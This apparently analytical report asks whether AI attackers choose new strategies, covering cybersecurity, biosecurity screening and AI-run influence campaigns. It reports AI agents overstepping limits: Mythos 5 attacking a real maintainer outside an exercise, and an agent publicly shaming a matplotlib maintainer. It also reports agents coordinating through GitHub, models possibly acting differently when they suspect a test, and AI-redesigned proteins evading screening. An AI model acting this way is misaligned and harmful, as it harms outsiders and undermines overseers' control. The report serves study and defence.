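Whether Mythos 5 chose differently from people depends on which people we compare it with. Whoever was behind Jia Tan would have found Mythos 5's plan familiar. But a professional hired to attack a practice network would almost certainly not attack a stranger's software to get into it, and none of the ten people in the university study went outside the agreed limits. Mythos 5 did a hired tester's job using a spy's methods. ATT&CK lists those methods, but employers can't learn from it that their own testers might use them.

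A similar case happened outside any test. According to Anthropic, an autonomous agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular charting library, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. People have long used public shaming to get their way, but it is unusual to use it over a routine code change.

### More effort or a different choice

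Agencies had already reported that AI frameworks search exhaustively, and the university study shows an AI system following many leads at once. AISI thinks the agent in the July incident acted as it did largely because it kept looking for a way to complete a hard task. Exhaustive search, following many leads at once and persistence can make an attack succeed where a person's would have failed, but none of them is a new kind of act.

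One way to separate effort from choice is to ask what a person in the same position would do with unlimited time. The professional who noticed the directory server would probably have gone back to it, so ARTEMIS differed in effort when it did more of the same work. Inventing several people and harassing a volunteer was a different choice, because a hired tester would not have done that even with more time.

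The hardest behaviour to classify is cooperation between agents in separate runs. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found these instructions and followed them. Criminals also share accounts and tools, but usually because they have some reason to trust each other or expect payment. These agents had the same task, but they helped agents they didn't know and got nothing in return.

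Leaving material that another agent can continue from is the best candidate for a new technique in the incident, because defenders then have to remove the material as well as stop the agent. AISI worked with GitHub to remove it. But this is one example from one exercise, and a catalogue could reasonably treat it as a new procedure for sharing resources until there are more.

### Whether Mythos 5 knew the target was real

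During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, it did not really choose to attack a stranger, and the comparison with Jia Tan would be misleading. AISI (2026) therefore investigated the incident as a possible alignment failure, in which a model does not reliably act as intended or respect its limits.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI experiment using the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 had been relying on just before it submitted the malicious code. AISI added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When AISI also added a section telling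 it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 attempts.

Yet when the researchers stopped and asked Mythos 5 about the situation, it usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, once the summary contained more than about four of the additions. So the model could draw the right conclusion from the information but often didn't act on it.

Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. Human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was to complete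 the task.

People also convince themselves of what suits them, so this does not make Mythos 5 a wholly unfamiliar kind of attacker. But it weakens a common safeguard. Companies tell hired testers what is out of bounds and rely on them to stop if they learn that the target is a member of the public. Human testers normally do stop, but in these replays the same information did not change the model's behavior.

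Not every AI system behaves like this. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
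| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A general claim about what "AI attackers" choose would have to cover rates of both 60% and 0%. The low rates are also hard to interpret, because the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate, by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack if it thought the internet was real. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, but in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

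When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5's 0% result may therefore partly reflect a lack of skill. If so, a more skilled model that was equally willing to attack would do so more often.

The 100 scenarios were also designed around an attack that AISI had already seen. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the main measure was how far the model went through five stages of a supply-chain attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also looked for other worrying behaviour, but the percentages measure how common one known strategy is, so a model that used a different one could score 0%.

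### Greater skill without a new strategy

Models can become much better at attacking without attacking in a new way. Epoch AI's review distinguishes finding a flaw in software from building an attack that uses it. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of building attacks, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

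The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, there were 142% more serious flaws on public record in April than in a typical month of 2025, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free model use to the organisations searching for them. Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

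The kinds of flaws are more relevant here than the number. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers but said that it found no entirely new classes of flaw. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily tested tool for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This suggests that the model is very skilled at finding familiar kinds of flaws. The evidence is limited because these organisations asked the model to find flaws in their code and did not ask how it would attack them. An attacker could also build a new strategy using only familiar flaws.

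Two other companies, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. Skilled people also do this, so the technique isn't new. But many organisations rate each flaw separately and fix the minor ones later, which becomes riskier if attackers can combine minor flaws with little effort.

More skilled models may also make more of the choices in an attack. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), one person with knowledge of the model says that it finds more than earlier models did, and from a weaker prompt. Earlier models needed detailed instructions, so the person writing the instructions chose much of the method. If an attacker only has to name a target, more of the strategy comes from the model. Attacks from 2025 may therefore reflect human choices more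 than attacks by later models will.

### Observing attackers who chose for themselves

Real attacks don't have the restrictions of a test, because nobody designed them to have a particular solution. Researchers can study them with a honeypot, a decoy computer that has no legitimate users, so anyone using it is an intruder. To tell AI agents from people, researchers can plant text that a language model might obey and a person would ignore, and measure how quickly the intruder replies.

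Both signals can mislead. An agent that ignores the planted text looks like a person, and a person who pastes it into a chatbot may look like an agent. If researchers classify fast intruders as AI, the finding that AI intruders are fast is circular, and any slow, careful agents end up in the human group. A decoy also mostly attracts intruders who try every machine they can reach, so it would probably have recorded nothing of an attack like the one Mythos 5 attempted, which targeted a particular person.

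Investigators can overlook an attack even when they have full records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers other tests in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are complete records of what a model did, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

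Anthropic initially missed one of its four known incidents, even though it knew which models to look at and had a record of their reasoning. AISI noticed its own incident only because general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving one of its systems, up to three days after the behaviour began. A company under attack by someone else's agent has no transcripts, so it would have to recognise an unfamiliar strategy from its effects, and it is least likely to recognise strategies missing from its catalogue.

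## Biosecurity lists and threats that are not on them

There have been too few biological attacks to fill a catalogue like ATT&CK, so defenders rely on lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, a short history of past perpetrators, and models of the stages an attacker would have to complete. These three sources depend on past cases to very different degrees.

### What the lists are based on

Most pathogens and toxins on a government's list are there because scientists know from natural disease or old state weapons programmes that they are dangerous. A list can therefore include an agent that no criminal has ever used, whereas ATT&CK requires evidence of a real attack. But an agent that nobody knows about will still be missing from the list.

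Suppliers of made-to-order DNA extend these lists through similarity screening. A customer sends in a sequence of genetic letters, and software looks for its closest match in a database. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) describes the UK's version. A sequence is "of concern" if it contributes to disease or toxicity and best matches a regulated agent, unless an unregulated organism also has it. The exception keeps screening from flagging genes that harmless species share with dangerous ones.

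Demonstrations did a lot to bring about this screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) cites a 2006 purchase of a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not adequately vetted the buyer. An industry consortium responded to episodes like this by promoting checks on customers and orders.

A list's legal wording can leave gaps even for familiar agents. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, Singapore's export law covers synthetic genetic material, but its domestic law lists only natural pathogens. France has added synthetic material to its lists without telling suppliers how to screen for it.

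### A century of cases

The best-known history of perpetrators is *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), by a researcher at the US National Defense University. Carus looked for every publicly reported case since 1900 in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. The 2001 revision covers 269 alleged cases. Carus could confirm 180, not counting covert operations by states.

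| What happened | Terrorist | Criminal | Other or uncertain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquired and used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or staged a hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

About three-quarters of the confirmed cases were threats or hoaxes. Five terrorist groups used or tried to use a biological agent, and only one is known to have harmed anyone. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella to keep local people from voting. About 751 people fell ill, and nobody died.

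A single harmful attack is too little data to estimate precisely how often to expect one. If such attacks happen at random and at a constant rate, one in a century is consistent with a true average anywhere from one every 4,000 years to more than five a century (a 95% interval). The survey also stops at the end of 2000. Its results would have been very different if it had covered one more year, because the anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001.

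The record also depends on how hard people look for cases. In an early version of the survey, only 3 of 12 terrorist cases dated from the 1990s, which suggested no great increase. After more research, the figure was 19 of 27. Some attacks may never come to light, because perpetrators usually want an outbreak to look natural. Even for the Oregon attack, the first official account did not appear until 1997, 13 years after the attack, compared with the seven months MITRE took to cover GTG-1002.

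Carus found that the agents terrorists and criminals acquired and used included some of little or no military value. Some analysts had assumed that terrorists would choose the agents that state weapons programmes had favoured. Carus doubts that anyone can predict which agent a perpetrator will choose, so relying on lists is risky.

Carus also cautions that future patterns may differ from past ones. There are so few past cases that they provide almost no evidence about whether AI-enabled attackers will behave like earlier perpetrators.

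### Stages an attacker must pass

A stage model lists the steps any attacker would have to take, which are broadly to form the intention, acquire an agent, make it usable and release it. These steps are based more on physical necessity than on past cases, so the model should also apply to new kinds of attackers.

Analysts can use such a model to estimate how much AI might matter. Suppose an attack has four independent stages and the attacker has a 50% chance of passing each one. The chance of passing all four is about 6%. If AI makes success at one stage certain, the overall chance doubles to 12.5%. If AI instead raises the chance at every stage to 80%, the overall chance is about 41%. Partial help at every stage can therefore matter more than complete help at one, and testing a single stage would not reveal this.

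A stage model can still be wrong about which stages are necessary. Carus describes Dark Harvest, a group protesting about an island that the British military had contaminated with anthrax in wartime tests. The group dumped contaminated soil, apparently from the island, at a government research site. The soil was very unlikely to hurt anyone, but the group did not have to produce the anthrax in it, so a model that treated production as necessary would have ruled the case out.

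### Testing the screening software

The main test of whether AI can defeat a biosecurity list concerns proteins. A gene holds the instructions for a protein, which is a chain of small units that folds into a shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and very different chains can fold into similar shapes. People can use AI design tools to change much of a chain while trying to keep its shape, so software that compares sequences might not detect a redesigned toxin.

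Researchers at Microsoft first tried this in 2023. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, they used AI to produce alternative versions of one known toxin and submitted the sequences to four DNA companies for screening. Nearly all the sequences passed. When they brought a paper on this to a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

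They then worked with DNA suppliers and the makers of screening software on a larger study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which *Science* published in October 2025. Working entirely on computers, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to redesign a range of natural proteins of concern and ran the results through several screening tools.

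At first, some of the tools could not reliably detect the redesigned proteins, and thousands of variants went unnoticed. The software makers updated their tools during the project. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (preprint, Wittmann et al.) reports that the tools then detected an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work like the original protein.

The 97% covers only the variants that the researchers judged most likely to work, while the thousands missed earlier included all kinds, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much detection improved. The 97% is also an average, which can hide a weak tool. If three tools detected 99% of variants and a fourth detected 91%, the average would be 97%, but the fourth would miss nine times as many as each of the others.

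The researchers also had to use computer measures, such as predicted structure, to judge which variants were likely to work. A protein can have almost the right overall shape and still fail because of a small error in the part that carries out its function, or because cells can't make it properly. The study therefore found a real weakness in the software, but did not show that AI can produce working toxins that escape detection. Some variants that the measures ranked low might also work.

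Wittmann and colleagues left the redesigned sequences and some of the methods out of the published paper because they could help someone evade screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, controls access to the withheld material. Restricting access protects suppliers that have not updated their software, but makes the work harder for outsiders to check.

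*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a follow-up test of whether four updated tools could also recognise short pieces of redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (genetic letters) without further changes, and new versions of the other two performed better than before. Horvitz nevertheless calls for other approaches to screening.

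This is because both studies began with proteins already known to be dangerous. In cybersecurity terms, the AI produced a new procedure for a known technique, and defenders recovered by widening the existing entry. Neither study tested for a harmful protein that resembled nothing in the database, which would be an unseen category. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre makes the same distinction and says that predicting future proteins of concern is a significant challenge.

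### Screening by what a sequence does

One response is to screen sequences by what they would do instead of what they resemble. Screeners can flag any sequence already known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if it comes from an unlisted organism. The US government planned to require this from October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, but a May 2025 executive order called for revising or replacing the government's whole screening framework. A more ambitious approach is to predict the function of a sequence that nobody has studied.

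Predicting function would help most with unfamiliar threats, but false alarms could make it impractical. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders, ten of them dangerous, and a program flags all ten along with 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to investigate about 10,000 harmless orders to find the ten dangerous ones. They might start approving flagged orders too quickly, and legitimate researchers would face delays.

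Function also depends on context, so the same protein can be harmless in one organism and harmful in another. A program that learns from known harmful proteins to predict harm would depend less on past examples than a similarity search does, but it may still fail on a protein that causes harm in a new way.

Some engineered systems are hard to fit into any list of organisms. Tucholski (2026) discusses such artificial systems in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, ranging from chemical mixtures that cannot reproduce to entities with their own genomes. Tucholski favours judging them by their properties, their intended use and where people will use them. This approach resembles starting from losses instead of past attacks, and it has the same drawback, since assessors must use judgement where a list would give a quick answer.

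Google DeepMind has tried another approach, putting a hidden mark in proteins that its tools design. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes the system, SynthID Bio, as a proof of concept. A supplier could recognise the mark without knowing what the protein does, but only if the designer had used a tool that adds one.

### Checking the customer

Suppliers can also confirm a customer's identity, ask what the DNA is for and find out whether the customer works somewhere that does such research. These checks require no knowledge of the threat, so they work equally well for a listed toxin and a previously unknown protein. They would also hinder an autonomous AI attacker, which has no laboratory or employer of its own.

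Customer checks work badly against people with legitimate jobs. Carus describes a Japanese physician who allegedly infected colleagues and patients, apparently out of anger at how the hospital had treated him during his training. A supplier that checked a hospital doctor would probably have found nothing wrong.

Laboratories can also avoid suppliers by making DNA on site with a benchtop synthesiser. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, who worked on the *Science* study, suggests that equipment makers should check their customers too. Diggans describes the aim as several layers of control, which is also the reasoning behind defence in depth in cybersecurity.

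Customer checks also do little good if a buyer can easily find a company that skips them. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) describe the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which are for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to companies that screen, 72% of all companies would catch a dangerous order. But an attacker who knew which companies were in the other 28% could order from one of them, so 72% would overstate the chance of stopping that attacker. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which companies might let an order through.

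### Looking for outbreaks without knowing the pathogen

Most tests for disease look for a particular pathogen. Pathogen-agnostic surveillance instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as a city's sewage, and looks for anything unusual, including sequences that are quickly becoming more common. It can detect a pathogen that isn't on any list, whether from nature, an accident or an attack.

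Its biggest limitation is that it works only after people are infected. Suppose the method can detect an infection once 1,000 people in a city have it, and the number of cases doubles every four days. An outbreak that starts with one person would be detected after about ten doublings, or 40 days. A method ten times as sensitive would detect it about 13 days sooner, which could do a great deal to limit an epidemic but would not prevent it.

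Surveillance also mainly defends against the rare attack that spreads, and does nothing about many of the attacks in the historical record. A toxin doesn't spread from person to person, and a poisoning with one victim would barely change a city's sewage. Of the 21 confirmed cases in which someone used or tried to use an agent, 16 were criminal. Apart from threats meant to terrify or extort, the most common criminal aim was murder.

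The United States does not yet have a nationwide system that works this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the country's biosecurity system is "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses the failures of existing monitoring during COVID-19 to plan a system that would run continuously.

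### The rules in late 2026

The United States has moved furthest towards verifying that suppliers screen. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesisers from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more.

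The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. Previously, the government relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, so its choices will largely determine whether American screening continues to depend on similarity to known agents.

The policy does not bind laboratories without federal funding, which do an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. Bills in both chambers of Congress could extend screening to the whole market. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy also applies only to new synthesisers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting. Gronvall adds that screening synthetic DNA does not cover other ways of modifying organisms.

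Screening remains voluntary in Britain. In October 2024 the UK government published guidance for everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA, a wider group than the American policy covers. By August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would require customer checks and reports of suspicious activity, according to the Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026).

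The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) noted in January. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* describes current practice in the EU as uneven and compares voluntary guidance, conditions attached to EU research funding, and a mandatory EU-wide rule. A mandatory rule would avoid the main gap in the American policy because it would apply regardless of who paid for the research.

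### The physical work

A good reason to worry less about AI and unlisted biological threats is that an attacker still has to do physical work. An AI agent can try thousands of routes into computer networks in a day, but cells take time to grow and a failed experiment can waste weeks. Using AI to do the thinking therefore saves a smaller share of the total effort in biology than in cybersecurity.

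The case of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, gives this reply some support. The cult had members with scientific training, including in microbiology, and it also tried to spread biological agents, but Carus found no evidence that it had managed to produce any. If the group mainly lacked practical skill, better written advice might not have been enough.

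Trials with beginners test this more directly. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either with or without AI models. The participants tried basic laboratory tasks chosen to stand in for the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

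Only about four or five people in each group succeeded, so the trial could have missed a meaningful benefit. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The results are therefore consistent with AI mildly hindering beginners or more than doubling their chances.

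The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than today's. It is decent evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but weak evidence about current models. It is even weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from help with design. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with newer models and people with different levels of experience to learn whether physical work still holds attackers back as much as it did.

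## Influence-operation frameworks and AI-run campaigns

An influence campaign needs little equipment. Most of the work is writing, translating and talking to people, which language models do well. If cheaper labour leads attackers to new strategies, influence operations are a likely place to find them. Investigators have also caught enough operations to compile detailed catalogues, so there is more to test than in biosecurity.

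### How the two frameworks divide a campaign

DISARM, the open catalogue modelled on ATT&CK, divides a campaign into four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) describes planning as setting goals and strategies, and preparing as assembling people, networks, channels and content. Each phase contains tactics, which contain techniques. For example, the tactic Plan Objectives includes the technique of organising citizens around a state's messages, according to the DISARM Project's *Techniques*.

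The DISARM Foundation's *Report March 2026* (2026) describes DISARM as a checklist of behaviours "commonly seen during influence operations". Its basic unit is a behaviour, and posts and accounts are evidence of behaviours. It lists techniques for producing AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Analysts can use these to record that content was AI-generated, but not whether an AI system coordinated the accounts that posted it.

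*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) describes Meta's Online Operations Kill Chain, which has ten phases, each of them a tactic: acquiring assets, disguising assets, gathering information, coordinating and planning, testing platform defences, evading detection, indiscriminate engagement, targeted engagement, compromising assets, and enabling longevity. Assets include accounts, websites, bank accounts and rented offices. An operation is a coordinated set of harmful activities by one attacker, and investigators apply the phases to one operation at a time.

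Both frameworks can record that many accounts acted together, because neither treats accounts in isolation. Two of the kill chain's design principles matter more for AI-run campaigns. Nimmo and Hutchins limit it to behaviour that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, and optimised it for operations in which people target other people.

### Old methods and small audiences

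Most of the campaigns that AI companies have reported fit these categories. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes attackers who typically used AI alongside "more traditional tools", including websites and social media accounts. One Chinese user's status reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and dozens of tactics. ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help.

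OpenAI also found an unusually good case for comparing the effect of AI-written text with the effect of the account that posts it. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network, generated seven tweets from one prompt, and six accounts each posted one. The most popular tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. The use of AI can't explain the gap in views, since all six tweets were AI-generated, but followers may not explain the whole gap either, because views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and followers by about 725.

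Investigators often measure reach with the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6. OpenAI put two operations at the low end of category 4 because news sites in Argentina and Africa had published the operations' articles. Yet the operation that placed articles in Argentina typically drew fewer than ten reactions per Facebook post.

Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026 and placed seven of them in the bottom three categories. In one, a French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of what investigators identified drew little visible interest from real people. Material reached the widest audience when state broadcasters aired it on their existing radio and television channels.

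These cases are good evidence that an operation can produce a lot of content without finding an audience. They are weaker evidence that AI-run campaigns fail, because Anthropic banned several of the operators before they could build an audience, and it can't track content that leaves its platform.

Reports from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) are consistent with a change in scale more than in kind. In February 2026, the group had "not yet observed" influence operators achieving breakthroughs that fundamentally changed the threat. In May, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers in general.

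OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) identifies one apparently "novel tactic", in which fake American and Chinese-immigrant personas encouraged a real influencer's criticism of the United States. In the kill chain, this is at most a new technique, because targeted engagement already includes approaching real people and drawing them into an operation. It also didn't require AI, since a person could have written the same messages.

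### A propaganda site before and after AI

Company reports seldom show what an operation was like before it used AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, before and after it adopted AI. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. After that date, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a political slant. The researchers knew this because the published text sometimes included parts of the model's instructions.

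The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times that of the busier part of the earlier period. They used the busier part as the baseline because the site had slowed in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that other changes at the site, such as extra staff, contributed to the increase.

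DC Weekly's range of sources also widened. Before the switch it relied on a few highly partisan sites, and afterwards it also used mainstream news and translated Russian state media. To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues had a program estimate what share of each article concerned each of 28 topics. They then calculated the article's entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread across topics:

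H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share of the article about the first topic, and so on. An article wholly about one topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores about 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45 after the switch.

This is weaker evidence of a wider range than it appears, because the average measures how mixed each article was, not how varied the whole site was. A site with one article purely about crime and another purely about football would score 0. The wider choice of sources is more convincing evidence.

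To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 American adults, using ten articles from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but chance could explain the difference. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

AI therefore seems to have let the operators produce more articles without a noticeable loss of quality. But the comparison was with articles copied from partisan websites, so it does not show how AI compares with a skilled propagandist writing from scratch. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look genuine, so that the operators could pass off a few invented stories as news. One of those stories, about yachts that Ukraine's president had supposedly bought, spread to tens of thousands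 of social media users, including members of the US Congress.

The kill chain already has a category that covers DC Weekly, posing as a fictional news outlet. One of its worked examples is a Russian site from 2020 that copied articles from real outlets.

### How much of the swarm threat is a forecast

The main argument that existing categories fall short concerns groups of AI-controlled accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious swarm by five properties. Its agents have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt in real time to people's responses, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

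Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule. A swarm of AI-run accounts could behave like a crowd of different people who happen to agree, and adjust its approach based on what worked. Schroeder and colleagues' main claims have very different levels of support. They distinguish what has happened from what they expect, and call the harms to democracy "conditional claims".

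| Claim | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies | Documented |
| Deepfakes appeared in 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Documented |
| Some pro-Kremlin sites publish mainly for programs that collect AI training data | Inferred from the sites' design and low human traffic |
| One attacker runs thousands of AI personas that coordinate in real time | Forecast |
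| Swarms run millions of small experiments and spread the most successful messages | Forecast |
| A false consensus gradually changes a community's opinions, language and identity | Forecast |
| Manufactured doubts about courts and election bodies make emergency rule acceptable | Forecast, described as an extreme case |

Some later evidence supports parts of the forecast. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators used a shared AI agent that had long-term memory and could keep producing material without a person directing each session. The agent also impersonated a real activist in live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

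This operation had persistent memory, a shared goal, several platforms and some ability to respond to people. But humans supervised it through an approval committee and a formal review process. A Bangladeshi operation in the same report needed much less supervision, but it produced fake news in fixed batches, and there is no sign that it adapted to its audience. None of the nine cases clearly has all five properties of a swarm.

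Published assessments differ on how far attackers have got. *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026), from the NATO-accredited StratCom COE, states that adversaries "now deploy" AI systems that can adopt personas dynamically and imitate human behaviour. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from fake personas that people still largely direct, and concludes that fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed". The second assessment fits the published cases better, but a successful swarm would be hard to recognise, so the lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that there are none.

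### Conversations that used to need a person

People have always been able to change minds through long conversations, but each conversation takes a persuader's time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI can change minds this way in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for an average of nine minutes, and then rated it again.

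A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than a 200-word message written by the same model. With GPT-4.5, a conversation moved opinions 52% further than a message. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Personalising the arguments added only 0.43 points on average. This is some evidence that swarms would gain little by tailoring their messages, although the experiments tailored arguments to individuals and did not imitate a community's culture. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Telling one version of GPT-4o to focus on information made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

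Unlike these experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI out-persuaded elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them.

The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, its advantage over debaters who had extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The AI seems to have won by supplying information, as people can, but more of it and faster.

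Among participants the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The participants had also agreed to take part in paid research, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. An influence operation would have to find people willing to talk for that long. Impersonating the Iranian activist partly avoided this problem, because his contacts already had a reason to reply.

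### Whether scale makes a new category

A campaign that paid people to hold a 14-minute conversation with each of 100,000 voters would need about 23,000 hours of their time, which would cost £700,000 at the £30 an hour that the debaters earned. AI agents could hold thousands of these conversations at once, which would make a strategy that few groups could afford available to many. But each conversation would still count as targeted engagement in the kill chain.

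Scale alone therefore doesn't make a new category, but as in cybersecurity, it does make past cases a poor guide to how common a behaviour will be. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that before language models, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its peak during the 2016 US election, or only about 2.5 items per person. The agency's reach was also narrow, with 1% of Twitter users seeing 70% of its content there, and Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

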